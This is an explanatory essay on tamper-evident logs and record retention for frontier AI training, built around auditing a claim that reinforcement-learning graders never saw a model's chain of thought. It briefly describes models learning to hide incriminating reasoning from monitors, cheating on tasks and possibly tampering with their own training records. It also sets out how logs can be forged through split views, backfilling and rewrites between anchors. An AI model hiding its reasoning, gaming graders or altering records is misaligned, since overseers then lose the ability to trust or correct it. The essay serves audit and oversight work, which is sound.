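# Tamper-evident logs and records retention for frontier AI training runs

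## What a training run leaves behind and what a record must prove

A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect later changes but does not prevent them. Records retention means keeping documents for a fixed period so that people can check them later. Drug manufacturers and financial firms have long experience with both. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, turned to the subject recently.

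Training records matter because developers make claims about how they trained a model, and outsiders cannot check most of those claims by using the model. A company might state that it kept a certain collection of books out of the training data, or that it used a particular oversight method throughout. Safety arguments now rely partly on such claims. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). The long-term aim is a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence to continue safely. One is that training did not give the model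 an incentive to subvert its developers, and checking that claim requires records of the training.

### From raw data to a released model

Engineers begin a training run by collecting text, code and images from web crawls, suppliers and the company's own systems. They filter the material, remove duplicates and cut the text into tokens, the short pieces that a model reads. This work leaves behind snapshots of the sources, the filtering code and a data manifest, which lists the files in a dataset with the origin and version of each. Records easily become incomplete at this stage. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that a crawling service can change how it removes duplicates, or an engineer can alter a routing rule, and so change the composition of the dataset although nobody has touched the training code. The change affects the model unnoticed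 unless the pipeline records the state of the source when it collects the data. Tools such as DVC and lakeFS help with a later step by giving each state of a dataset a fixed reference that engineers can record for a training run.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across this corpus, usually over weeks or months on thousands of processors. The training configuration specifies the data mixture, model size, learning rate and, in later stages, the reward signals and what the graders can see. During the run, software records metrics such as the loss, which measures the model's prediction error.

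The software also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Suppose a run lasts 100,000 steps and saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. If a machine fails at step 41,300, engineers restart from step 41,000. The weights alone are enough to use the model, but resuming the run exactly also requires the optimizer state, the running statistics that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, and a common type of optimizer that keeps two further four-byte numbers per weight adds 8 terabytes. All hundred checkpoints would fill a petabyte, so developers are tempted to delete most of them.

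Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant or an agent. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers written by people or earlier models. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The grader may be an ordinary program, such as a set of tests for code the model wrote, or another language model that reads the transcript. An episode is one attempt, with its task, transcript and reward. At this stage developers accumulate task environments, grader prompts, graded episodes and notes on interventions, such as the removal of a task on which the model had learned to cheat. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends that developers also record where human feedback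 came from and everything they derived from it, including the later training runs that use it.

Evaluation overlaps with training because developers test intermediate checkpoints as well as the final one. A score is of little use to later readers without the test version and the limits the testers knew about when they signed off. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the company's determinations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Each of these steps should leave a document with a name and a date. Engineering tools tend to miss approvals. Experiment trackers log settings, dataset versions and metrics for the developers' own use. Ojewale and colleagues want approvals, waivers and their reasons in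 the same trail as the technical data, including the approval to start a large training run.

The table lists the main records and who could alter them. Permissions differ between companies, and the right-hand column is inferred from who does the work.

| Record | What it holds | Who can usually change or delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Programs for data processing, training and grading | Engineers with write access; repository administrators, who can rewrite the history of edits |
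| Training configuration | Settings for each stage, including the graders' inputs | Researchers on the run, often while it is in progress |
| Data manifest | Files, origins and versions | Data engineers; an outside supplier can change the source behind an entry |
| Checkpoints | Weights, with or without optimizer state | Storage administrators; automatic clean-up jobs |
| Metrics | Loss, rewards and hardware faults over time | Owners of the tracking project, who can relabel or delete a run |
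| Graded episodes | Tasks, transcripts, grader inputs and scores | Researchers on the run; storage administrators; conceivably the model itself |
| Approvals | Decisions, conditions and waivers | The approver; administrators of the document system |

OpenAI's guidelines take into account the possibility that a model could tamper with records. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend keeping transcripts of AI agents in write-once storage, which prevents files from being changed or deleted until a set date. The purposes the newspaper gives include making it harder for agents to hide what they have done and protecting the transcripts from careless edits by staff.

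### A claim about graders

A developer might claim, for example, that its automated graders were never given the model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning, meaning that the text of the reasoning was never in the input of the program that computed the reward. The chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts, and developers monitor it for signs of cheating or more serious misbehaviour. If a grader scores that reasoning, training favours reasoning that the grader scores highly, and the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts while it continues to misbehave.

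The practice is OpenAI's. The Indian Express reports that, under the September guidelines, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI presented these as initial guidelines that it expects to revise. The developer in the example makes a stronger claim, that a particular run obeyed the rule.

Such an assertion can be false without anybody lying. A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL" by Redwood Research, a safety research group, reports that graders had access to chains of thought in some of the reinforcement learning behind recent OpenAI models. OpenAI found this out when it built a system to detect such access and scanned its earlier runs, so an employee who answered the question before the scan could have given the wrong answer in good faith. The reviewer largely agreed with OpenAI that its exposure had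 probably done little damage. The same review puts the exposure at 8% of episodes for three Anthropic models, Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

The model's behaviour would not necessarily have revealed the mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that the general pressure in training to look good can mask many faults, even harmful ones. The evidence has to come from the run's records, and OpenAI could scan its earlier runs only because it had kept records of them.

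### What an auditor would need nine months later

Suppose the developer releases the model in January and an auditor arrives in October. By then, some of the researchers have left, and the company has trained two successor models on the same machines.

The auditor needs a list of every reinforcement learning run that contributed to the released weights, including restarts and side branches. Cesarano and Monperrus call a map of these derivations a lineage graph and find that current software records only part of it.

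For each run, the auditor needs the grader's configuration, including every change made during the run, and the code that assembled the grader's input. Neither is enough alone. For example, a configuration might list "task" and "final answer" as the grader's inputs while a template elsewhere in the code pastes in the whole transcript. The code also depends on other people's software. Cesarano and Monperrus measured a reference stack of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems and found that it pulls in 11,508 further packages, about 392 million lines in all, so a version number for the developer's own programs identifies only a small part of the code that ran.

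The most direct evidence is the text that the graders received. An auditor could check a random sample of episodes for reasoning in the graders' inputs. If 8% of episodes were exposed, a sample of 100 would miss the exposure about once in 4,000 attempts. But the claim is that exposure never happened, and rare exposure is harder to find by sampling. If it affected one episode in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 would miss it nine times in ten, and the auditor would need some 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. It would be better to compare every grader input with the reasoning from the same episode, which is a fairly mechanical task.

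That search requires the developer to have kept all the text, and storage cost is a weak reason to delete it. The Redwood reviewer roughly guessed that the reinforcement learning behind one OpenAI model might have totaled ten trillion tokens. At about four bytes per token, that is 40 terabytes, the size of four full checkpoints in the example above. Storing the grader inputs separately might double that.

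The auditor also has to link these episodes to the released model, or the developer could hand over the archive of a similar but cleaner run. Intermediate checkpoints and metrics help because they show how the weights changed from one stretch of training to the next.

Even perfect records showing that graders never saw the chain of thought in a training run would not establish that the chain of thought is trustworthy, which needs other evidence. The Redwood review notes that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, so a model from such a run may inherit habits from a predecessor whose reasoning a grader did score. It adds that rewards on a model's final outputs can also change its reasoning.

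Outsiders have begun to get some of this material. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data and conversations with staff, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside the company for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that Apollo will get results from reinforcement learning runs, including rewards and any available reasoning traces, which comes close to the auditor's list.

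The assessments are limited by OpenAI's control over access. It may withhold material on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, though not merely because it is unfavourable, and it selects the employees whom Apollo may interview. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) contrasts this with METR's view that evaluators should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* makes the more specific criticism that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The rule about graders is one of those practices.

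Interviews cannot replace missing records. Under the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. An auditor working in October, when memories have faded, needs documents for that independent confirmation.

### Hashes and signatures

Suppose the developer hands over a configuration file that bars the graders from seeing the chain of thought. The auditor's basic tool for checking whether this file governed the run is a hash, a short fixed-length fingerprint of a file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 64 characters. If a file contains only the character 0, for "graders cannot see the reasoning", its hash starts with 5feceb66. If the 0 is changed to a 1, the hash starts with 6b86b273, and the remaining characters differ as well. Nobody knows a practical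 way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

A hash can show that a file is unchanged only if someone other than the developer holds the original hash. Otherwise, a developer who edits the file can quickly compute a new hash and present it with the edited version. If the developer gave the hash to an outsider when the run began, an auditor can later recompute it from the file and compare the two. Such a hash is a commitment, meaning that it fixes the file's content without disclosing it.

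A digital signature ties a file to a person or an organisation. The signer holds a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Suppose the head of the run signs the hash of the configuration file in March. When the auditor checks the signature against the public key in October, the check fails if even one character of the file has changed or if the signature was made with a different key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key endorsed this exact content, but not when. The same person could sign a new file in September and type a March date into it. The developer can rule that out only if, in March, it sent the signature to an outside party or entered it in an append-only log, whose state outsiders track so that nobody can remove or change an entry unnoticed.

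Checkpoints are harder to verify. A hash of the released weights identifies them exactly, so the auditor can be sure of examining the right model. With ordinary software, the auditor could also rebuild the program from its source code and check whether the hashes match. Training does not repeat bit for bit, so, as Cesarano and Monperrus argue, a matching hash does not show whether the described procedure produced the checkpoint. They distinguish files whose behaviour a person can work out by reading them, such as scripts and configurations, from trained files such as weights, where reading does not help.

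### Three questions about any record

The auditor has to ask whether each record in the archive is complete, whether it was true when its author wrote it, and whether anyone has changed it since.

Hashes, signatures and append-only logs are used to detect changes to a record. In the example, they would expose a developer who corrected the line about the graders' inputs after hearing of the audit. They work equally well for every kind of file, and the mathematics behind them is strong.

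Completeness is harder to prove than authenticity, because every line of an archive can be authentic while the archive lacks the one environment in which the graders did see the reasoning. Ojewale and colleagues ask for records that cover the whole life of a model, with explicit entries wherever one organisation hands work to another. To test for gaps, an auditor has to compare the archive with something that other people or systems produced. If the metrics run to 50,000 steps of reinforcement learning and the stored episodes cover 46,000, the auditor can ask about the other 4,000. Legal duties, such as the documentation rules in the European Union's AI Act, determine some of what must exist, but a developer can hold every document the law names and still have deleted the grader inputs.

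Whether an entry was true when written is the hardest of the three to establish. An engineer may enter "graders: no access to reasoning" because that was the plan, even if the graders did have access, and a signature and a log will then preserve the error. Backfilling means dishonestly presenting entries written after the event as contemporaneous. A backfilled entry can pass every test for alteration because nobody changed it after it was written. Software that stores each grader input as it sends it leaves less room for either problem than a form that a person completes later, but the auditor still has to trust whoever controls that software.

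## What the mathematics of append-only logs guarantees

An outsider who holds the hash of one file can tell whether that file has changed. A training run produces millions of records over several months, and append-only logs extend the same check to all of them and to their order. Researchers developed the methods for other purposes, such as dating inventions and catching wrongly issued website certificates. The early methods assume a fairly trustworthy record keeper. Later ones require much less trust, which matters here because the developer writes the training log and has an interest in what it contains.

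### Linked timestamps

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) starts from the laboratory notebook. An inventor writes dated entries on numbered, sewn-in pages and leaves no page blank, so a later insertion leaves traces. A digital file has no paper to inspect. The simplest substitute is a service that stores a copy of every file with its arrival date, but such a service can read its clients' secrets and has to store everything they send. If clients send only a hash of each file, the service neither sees nor stores the file itself. If the service also adds the date and signs the result, it doesn't need to keep records. It could still collude with a client and sign a false date.

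Their answer was to link each certificate to earlier ones. Each certificate contains the time, the client's identity and the hash of the document, together with the same details from the previous certificate and a hash of that certificate's own links. Reduced to its core, this is a hash chain. If X(1), X(2) and so on are the records, each link is

```
C(n) = hash( C(n−1) ‖ X(n) )
```

where ‖ means joining two strings end to end and C(0) is a fixed starting value. Every link depends on all the records before it. If an engineer changes X(3), then C(3) changes, so C(4) changes, and so on to the end of the chain.

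If a client asks the service in September for a certificate dated March, the service would have to fit the new hash between two March certificates that other clients already hold. The later of the two contains details of its true predecessor, which would not match the new certificate. The service can't date a document forward either, because next month's certificate has to contain details of requests that nobody has made yet. Haber and Stornetta thought the only possible fraud was to invent a whole false chain, long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. A challenger can test for this by asking the clients before and after the disputed request for their certificates.

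This defence mostly disappears for a training log, because the neighbours in the chain would be the developer's own machines, which submit configurations, checkpoints and graded episodes one after another. A challenger who contacted those neighbours would only be contacting the developer.

### A chain that only its author holds

Suppose a training log has 100 million entries and nobody outside the company has seen any of it. The developer can replace an early entry and recompute every later link. At a million hashes a second, a modest rate for one computer, this takes 100 seconds. The result is a valid hash chain, so an auditor who later recomputes all of it will find no error.

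Signatures slow down a developer that wants to rewrite its own log but don't prevent it, because the developer holds the signing key. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a prototype that signed a new commitment for every event and handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core. At that rate, re-signing 100 million entries would take about 16 hours, and less time with more cores.

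### Forward-secure logs

A different method protects existing log entries from someone who breaks in later. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee worked on it in the late 1990s, as did Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey. In a simple version, the logging machine starts with a secret key A(1), and a trusted party elsewhere keeps a copy. The machine attaches a tag to the first entry that only a holder of A(1) can compute. It then calculates A(2) = hash(A(1)), erases A(1), uses A(2) for the second entry, and so on.

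An intruder who takes over the machine after entry 5,000 finds only the key for entry 5,001. Nobody knows a practical way to run the hash function backwards, so the intruder cannot recover the earlier keys or forge tags for the first 5,000 entries. Cryptographers call this property forward security, or forward integrity in the case of logs. The trusted party can compute every key from the first one, A(1), and check every tag.

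The intruder can still write anything from entry 5,001 onwards. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system for logging the actions of AI agents and, following Schneier and Kelsey, states the same limit. Once an attacker fully controls the machine, the system cannot guarantee that new entries are true. The intruder could also cut off the end of the log. Someone who holds a later entry would notice, but otherwise a shortened log looks like one that stopped earlier.

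Forward security suits cases where the threat is a resentful employee or a model that has gained access to the storage system. It does not protect the auditor against the developer, who could keep a copy of A(1) and later recompute all the tags. Crosby and Wallach therefore treat the log operator as untrusted throughout, and assume instead that at least one auditor is incorruptible and that the auditors regularly demand proofs.

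### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

To connect an entry in a hash chain to a later link, an auditor needs a hash for every entry in between. Crosby and Wallach calculated that a proof for a randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million events would need 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes. A proof in their own design, the history tree, needed about 3 kilobytes.

The history tree builds on the Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the pairs in pairs, until a single hash, the root, remains. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, specified a very similar tree for public logs of website certificates. Their definition has two formulas:

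```
leaf = hash( 0 ‖ entry )
node = hash( 1 ‖ left child ‖ right child )
```

The single bytes 0 and 1 distinguish the hash of a log entry from the hash of two joined hashes. Without them, a dishonest operator could join two neighbouring hashes from inside the tree and present the result as a logged entry.

The eight entries in a small training log might be, in order, the data manifest, the training code, the training configuration, a checkpoint, a batch of graded episodes, a second checkpoint, a change to the grader's settings and the final checkpoint. For large files, the entry would hold only a hash of the file. The letters a to h denote the eight leaf hashes, and every other node is named after the leaves below it.

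```
                    abcdefgh  (root)
                 /            \
             abcd              efgh
            /    \            /    \
          ab      cd        ef      gh
         /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
        a    b  c    d    e    f  g    h
entry:  1    2  3    4    5    6  7    8
```

The developer wants to prove that the configuration it hands over is the third entry in this log. The auditor already has the root. The developer supplies the configuration entry and three hashes, d, ab and efgh, which together form an inclusion proof. The auditor then makes four calculations:

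```
c        = hash( 0 ‖ configuration entry )
cd       = hash( 1 ‖ c ‖ d )
abcd     = hash( 1 ‖ ab ‖ cd )
abcdefgh = hash( 1 ‖ abcd ‖ efgh )
```

If the last result equals the root, the configuration is in the log at that position. If the developer has changed even one character of it, c changes, and so does every hash above it. To get the same root, the developer would need false values for d, ab or efgh, which would require finding two different inputs with the same hash.

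The auditor learns nothing about the other seven entries except three hashes, which helps keep those entries confidential. But a very short entry, like the file containing only a 0 or a 1 in the earlier example, is easy to guess, since anyone can hash both possibilities and compare. Adding a long random string to each entry before hashing prevents this.

### Consistency proofs

An inclusion proof concerns the log at one moment. The auditor also needs to know that the October log still contains every entry from the March log, unchanged and in the same order.

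Suppose an outsider received the root when the log had only its first six entries. When the number of entries is not a power of two, the rule of Laurie and colleagues is to put the largest possible power of two on the left, here four entries, and the remainder on the right. The old root was therefore hash(1 ‖ abcd ‖ ef). The log now has eight entries, and the developer supplies a consistency proof of three hashes, ef, gh and abcd. The outsider checks both roots against these same values:

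```
old root = hash( 1 ‖ abcd ‖ ef )
new root = hash( 1 ‖ abcd ‖ hash( 1 ‖ ef ‖ gh ) )
```

Suppose the developer altered the configuration after the sixth entry. The left half of the altered log has a different hash, and the developer built the new root from it. To pass the check, the developer must supply one value for abcd that fits both equations. The original value fits only the first equation and the altered value fits only the second, so no value fits both. The outsider can detect the change with three hashes, without reading any entries.

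Both kinds of proof grow very slowly. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. Since 100 million lies between 2²⁶ and 2²⁷, an inclusion proof in a log of that size has at most 27 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 864 bytes. A consistency proof has at most one more hash. The tree itself contains about 200 million hashes, or 6.4 gigabytes, which is tiny beside a checkpoint of several terabytes. (The prototype of Crosby and Wallach needed 3 kilobytes partly because its proofs can contain a path to the latest entry as well as one to the entry in question.)

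Efficient proofs do not help if only the developer holds the roots. Rewriting is even easier in a tree than in a chain, because changing an entry affects only its leaf and the 27 nodes above it. The developer could recompute those 28 hashes in a small fraction of a second.

### Finding every entry of one kind

An auditor examining graders will ask for every change to their settings. An inclusion proof cannot show that the list of changes is complete, so with a plain Merkle tree the auditor has to read every entry in the log to check.

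Crosby and Wallach proposed a way round this called Merkle aggregation. The software that writes an entry can flag it, for example as "affects graders". A node carries the flag if either of its children does, and the hashes include the flags, so nobody can remove one later without changing the root. Suppose the third and seventh entries in the eight-entry log are flagged. The developer hands over those two entries and the hashes d, h, ab and ef, which are marked as unflagged. The auditor recomputes the root to confirm that no other entry in the log has the flag.

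The same technique allows the operator to delete old entries by agreement. The operator keeps the hash of each deleted branch and can prove that nothing in the branch had a flag such as "retain for ten years". This would be useful for training archives, where storage costs push developers to discard checkpoints and a blanket ban on deletion is probably unrealistic. The technique relies on entries being flagged correctly when they are written. If the software fails to flag a change to the grader, the proof of completeness will still succeed and the auditor will miss the change.

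### Signed tree heads and split views

In the design of Laurie and colleagues, the outsider gets the root from a signed tree head, which the log operator issues regularly. The tree head contains the root, the number of entries and the time, all under the operator's digital signature. The operator therefore cannot later deny having issued that root, though it could have entered a false time.

A dishonest developer can also keep two logs, which is called a split view. Suppose the third entry allows the graders to read the model's reasoning in the log the engineers use, but forbids it in the log kept for the auditor. Both logs grow day by day with their own signed tree heads, and every inclusion proof and consistency proof succeeds in both. The developer must plan the deception from early in the run, but the mathematics described so far would not detect it.

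Comparing tree heads can reveal that the developer has shown the auditor a different log from the one it keeps internally. If an engineer had saved one tree head from the internal log, a little over a hundred bytes, and the auditor had one for the same number of entries, they would see two different roots signed with the same key. Laurie and colleagues described such a pair in 2013 as "cryptographic proof" of misbehaviour. If the tree heads cover different numbers of entries, the auditor can ask for a consistency proof between them, which the developer will be unable to produce.

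Getting a log's readers to compare tree heads is difficult. The 2013 Certificate Transparency specification expected readers to exchange tree heads, a practice known as gossip, but left the method to a later document. Its 2021 replacement, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, still left gossip undefined and stated that each log had to be treated as a trusted third party because it could show inconsistent views to different clients. Gossip is likely to be even harder for training logs, because a developer's log might have only three or four outside readers, all bound by confidentiality agreements, whereas anyone may read a certificate log.

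### Witnesses

A witness is an independent party that routinely makes this comparison. It needs to store only the last tree head it approved. When the operator presents a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof between the two and countersigns only if the proof is valid. An honest witness therefore approves only one history. The proof is under a kilobyte even for 100 million entries. The witness never sees the entries, so a developer could use outside witnesses without showing them its training methods.

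Protection against a split view depends on both the number of witnesses and the number of signatures an auditor requires. Suppose there are five witnesses and the auditor accepts a tree head only with four countersignatures. To support a split view, the developer needs four signatures on each of two conflicting tree heads, or eight in all. At least three witnesses must have signed both, so the developer has to corrupt three of them. If the auditor accepted three signatures, one corrupt witness would be enough.

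Haber and Stornetta had proposed something similar in 1991. In their second scheme, a pseudorandom generator uses the document's hash to choose which people must sign it. If half of all possible signers were corruptible and the scheme required 80 signatures, a forger would have to try about 2⁸⁰ hashes, roughly a million billion billion, to find one that selected only corrupt signers. A fixed group of witnesses lacks this protection, because the developer knows from the start whom it would have to corrupt. The witnesses' financial and managerial independence from the developer probably matters more than their exact number.

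### Outside timestamps

A developer can also publish the root somewhere it does not control. The company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) includes photographs from 2018 of Haber with a copy of the New York Times containing the current hash. To back-date a document, a forger would have to change every library's copy of the newspaper. Haber and Stornetta wrote in a later abstract, *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, that security depends on one-way hash functions and the reliable availability of certain hash values, so a published root is useful only if people can still find it when they need to check the log.

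An outside copy of a root with a trustworthy date is called an anchor. It can be a newspaper notice, a signature from a time-stamping company, a dated countersignature from a witness or an entry in a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues chose a blockchain. Their recorder groups events, computes a Merkle root for each group and combines it with the previous group's result:

```
R(t) = hash( M(t) ‖ R(t−1) )
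```

M(t) is the Merkle root of group t, and the recorder publishes only R(t), which is 32 bytes. If the operator deletes a whole group, the next published value no longer matches the log. In tests, the system detected every attempt to edit, delete or reorder entries or to fork the log, with no false alarms. The mathematics predicts this result, so the tests mainly show that the software works.

Based on measurements on a test network, they estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in groups of 100 would cost $2.30, or about a quarter of a cent for each of the 1,000 anchors. At that price, hourly anchors for a 90-day training run would cost about five dollars. They recommend a blockchain only for parties that have not agreed on anyone to trust. They think a hash chain in write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a transparency log or a time-stamping company may be cheaper and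 simpler where both sides have already agreed on an auditor.

### What an anchor fixes

If an outsider holds a root that covers the first n entries and received it at a known time T, and if it is infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash, then the developer can only ever present one entry for each of the n positions that passes the inclusion proof. That entry existed in exactly that form at time T. The developer may lose the entry or refuse to hand it over, but cannot substitute another.

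Loss is a practical problem because lost data cannot be recovered from the root. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the blockchain guarantees only that a commitment exists, and that the parties need a separate arrangement to keep the underlying data available. If the developer has deleted the grader inputs, the auditor can establish that a record was logged at position 41,300 and that the developer cannot produce it, but not what the graders saw.

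The second condition requires a hash function that resists a forger who chooses both inputs, which is harder than resisting one who has to match a given file. A developer could prepare two configuration files in advance, one that bars the graders from the reasoning and one that admits them, and look for versions of both with the same hash. Haber and Stornetta made this point about dishonest clients of their service. They also noted that if somebody breaks a hash function, all the timestamps that depend on it come into question, whereas a payment that a bank authenticated before the break remains valid. Their remedy is for the client to timestamp the old certificate again with a new function before the old one fails. Logs in the style of Certificate Transparency cannot change their hash function, so the operator has to freeze the log and start another. Over a retention period of ten years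 or more, a developer should plan for at least one such change.

An anchor at time T also does not show that the developer wrote the entry at T. Haber and Stornetta concluded that a timestamp is in general evidence only that nobody has back-dated the document. An entry anchored on 3 March might describe a run that ended in February. They suggested making the timestamp part of the event. In their example of a telephone switch, each call would begin with linking information from the previous call and pass on its own when it ended. Training software could do something similar by including the latest anchor in each new entry and committing the entry immediately. This would show that somebody assembled the entry between two known times, although the entry could still contain an old checkpoint.

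### The time between two anchors

Entries that no anchor covers yet can be rewritten as easily as the author-held chain. Suppose the 100 million entries are spread evenly over a 90-day run with hourly anchors, or about 46,000 entries an hour. At ten past two, an engineer notices that a template has been passing the model's reasoning to the graders. Before the next anchor at three, the engineer can replace the entries since two o'clock and recompute the chain in about a twentieth of a second. The three o'clock anchor will then commit the log to the false version. Daily anchors could give the engineer most of a day, and anchoring more often than hourly would shorten the window without eliminating it.

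How much this matters depends on when the motive to cheat arises. Haber and Stornetta described a company that handles many documents, a few of which turn out much later to be incriminating. If the company routinely timestamps everything, then by the time anyone knows which documents to alter, it is too late to alter them undetected. They called such documents "tamper-unpredictable", and much of a training record probably falls into this class. OpenAI learned of its graders' access to reasoning by scanning earlier runs. If it had anchored the entries at the time, nobody could have altered them later without detection. Hourly or even daily anchors would be enough for such cases. They offer little protection against a developer that intends to deceive from the beginning, because it can write false entries in the first place.

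The mathematics does not guarantee that a log's entries are true or that the log is complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as an explicit non-goal, since some events may never reach their recorder. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) note in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* that a certificate's presence in a public log does not guarantee that the certificate is good. The log works because website owners can read it and spot certificates they never requested. For a training run, however, usually only the developer knows what should be in the log.

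## Tools for fixing code, configurations and checkpoints

Engineers already use several tools that identify files by their hashes. They adopted these tools to find bugs and repeat results, so each one covers only what its users needed to fix for those purposes. Suppose again that a developer wants to prove in October that its graders received only the task and the final answer. The setting that controls this starts as a line in a file, then passes through a version-control system, a software image, a job launcher and a running program before any grader reads anything. An auditor has to follow it through each step.

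### Git commits

Git, the version-control system that nearly every software team uses, stores each saved state of a project as a commit:

```
tree        hash covering every file in the project
parent      identifier of the previous commit
author      name, e-mail address, date
committer   name, e-mail address, date
message     free text
```

The commit's identifier is a hash of these lines, including the parent's identifier. Commits therefore form a hash chain, and one identifier fixes the project's contents and entire history.

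Git normally copies a commit's two dates from the clock of the engineer's computer, but the engineer can set both to any value. A commit made in September and dated 3 March still has a valid identifier.

Engineers can also replace the history. A branch is a name that points to a commit, and anyone with enough rights can make it point to a different one. Git's commands for tidying history write new commits and move the branch to them, and a forced push moves the branch in the company's shared copy too. The old commits then belong to no branch, and Git's routine clean-up eventually deletes them. Engineers rewrite history every day for innocent reasons. Hosting services such as GitHub can forbid forced pushes, but an administrator can lift the ban. As with any hash chain, only a commit identifier saved outside the company is sure to expose a rewrite.

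Signed commits don't prove when a change was made, because the signature covers whatever date the engineer entered. The developer therefore has to enter each commit identifier in an anchored log on the day of the push. It should probably also log a SHA-256 hash of the files, because most repositories still use SHA-1, for which researchers produced two different files with the same hash in 2017. Git now detects that attack, but a record may have to last ten years, and someone could find a new attack in that time.

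### Container images

The same code can behave differently with different libraries, so engineers package a program and its libraries in a container image. The image's digest is a hash of a list of hashes, one for each layer of the image. A job can request an image by its digest, which always gives the same bytes, or by a tag such as "latest", which the image's owner can point to a different image. Cesarano and Monperrus note that when NVIDIA updates one of its shared base images, the environment changes for every training job that inherits from it. The digest does not cover the graphics driver on the host machine or any files or settings that the launcher adds when the job starts.

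Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured how much an unrecorded environment can matter for quantized models, which are copies compressed to fewer bits per weight so that they run on ordinary computers. Quantizing a model is far simpler than training one. But none of 198 popular repositories on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, recorded the full build environment, and only 19 named the release of the conversion program. An outsider using only these records could not have reproduced any of the files bit for bit.

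Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight files from four repositories on ordinary x86 processors, and five of eight on ARM processors, after supplying two missing details. These were whether the compiler merges a multiplication and an addition into a single rounding step, and the exact recipe for each part of certain models. The publishers had labelled the files with the name of a standard preset, which looked like a complete description but didn't specify the exact recipe. A training configuration that names a preset has the same weakness.

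### From the repository to the running job

Suppose the commit contains a file, `rl.yaml`, with these lines:

```
grader:
  model:  grader-v4
  inputs: [task, final_answer]
```

A researcher starts the run with this command:

```
train --config rl.yaml grader.inputs=[task,transcript]
```

The program reads the file and then applies the value from the command line, so the graders receive the whole transcript, including the model's reasoning. The repository has not changed. Researchers use such overrides many times a day to compare settings, so nobody would find this one suspicious.

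Feature flags are a second way to change a program's behavior outside version control. A flag is a switch that the program looks up in a separate service while it runs, so that engineers can turn a feature on without releasing new code. The repository contains the flag's name but not the value it had on a given date. Engineers also make live edits during a run, such as correcting a grader's prompt in a shared database or putting a better model behind the name `grader-v4`. Commercial models can also change while their names stay the same. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and users could not select the earlier version. A grader that a training run reaches by name could change in the same way halfway through the run.

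Some changes to a training run are hostile. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention reports from October 2024 that ByteDance had fired an intern for interfering with model training.

| Change | Trace in Git | Record that would capture it |
|---|---|---|
| Edit that the researcher never committed | None | Hashes of the files the job loaded |
| Command-line override | None | Full command and final settings |
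| Feature flag | The flag's name | The value and the time of each lookup |
| Live edit to a grader's prompt | None if the prompt is in a database | Hash of the prompt at each use |
| New model behind an old name | None | Hash of the grader's weights |

The most useful record is the resolved configuration, the full set of values after the program has applied every default, override and flag. The training program can save it at the start, at each restart and after every change, and send its hash to the log. A developer could also make the launcher require a recorded approval before accepting overrides of a few sensitive settings, such as the graders' inputs. The program would still have to hash each grader input as it sends it, because the settings alone do not show what the graders received.

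### Experiment trackers

Experiment trackers such as MLflow and Weights & Biases are the most likely place to find an override afterward, because the training program sends its own settings to them. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that engineers can regenerate a lost build log by repeating the build, but cannot repeat a training run exactly. The tracker's entry may therefore be the only authoritative record of how a checkpoint was produced.

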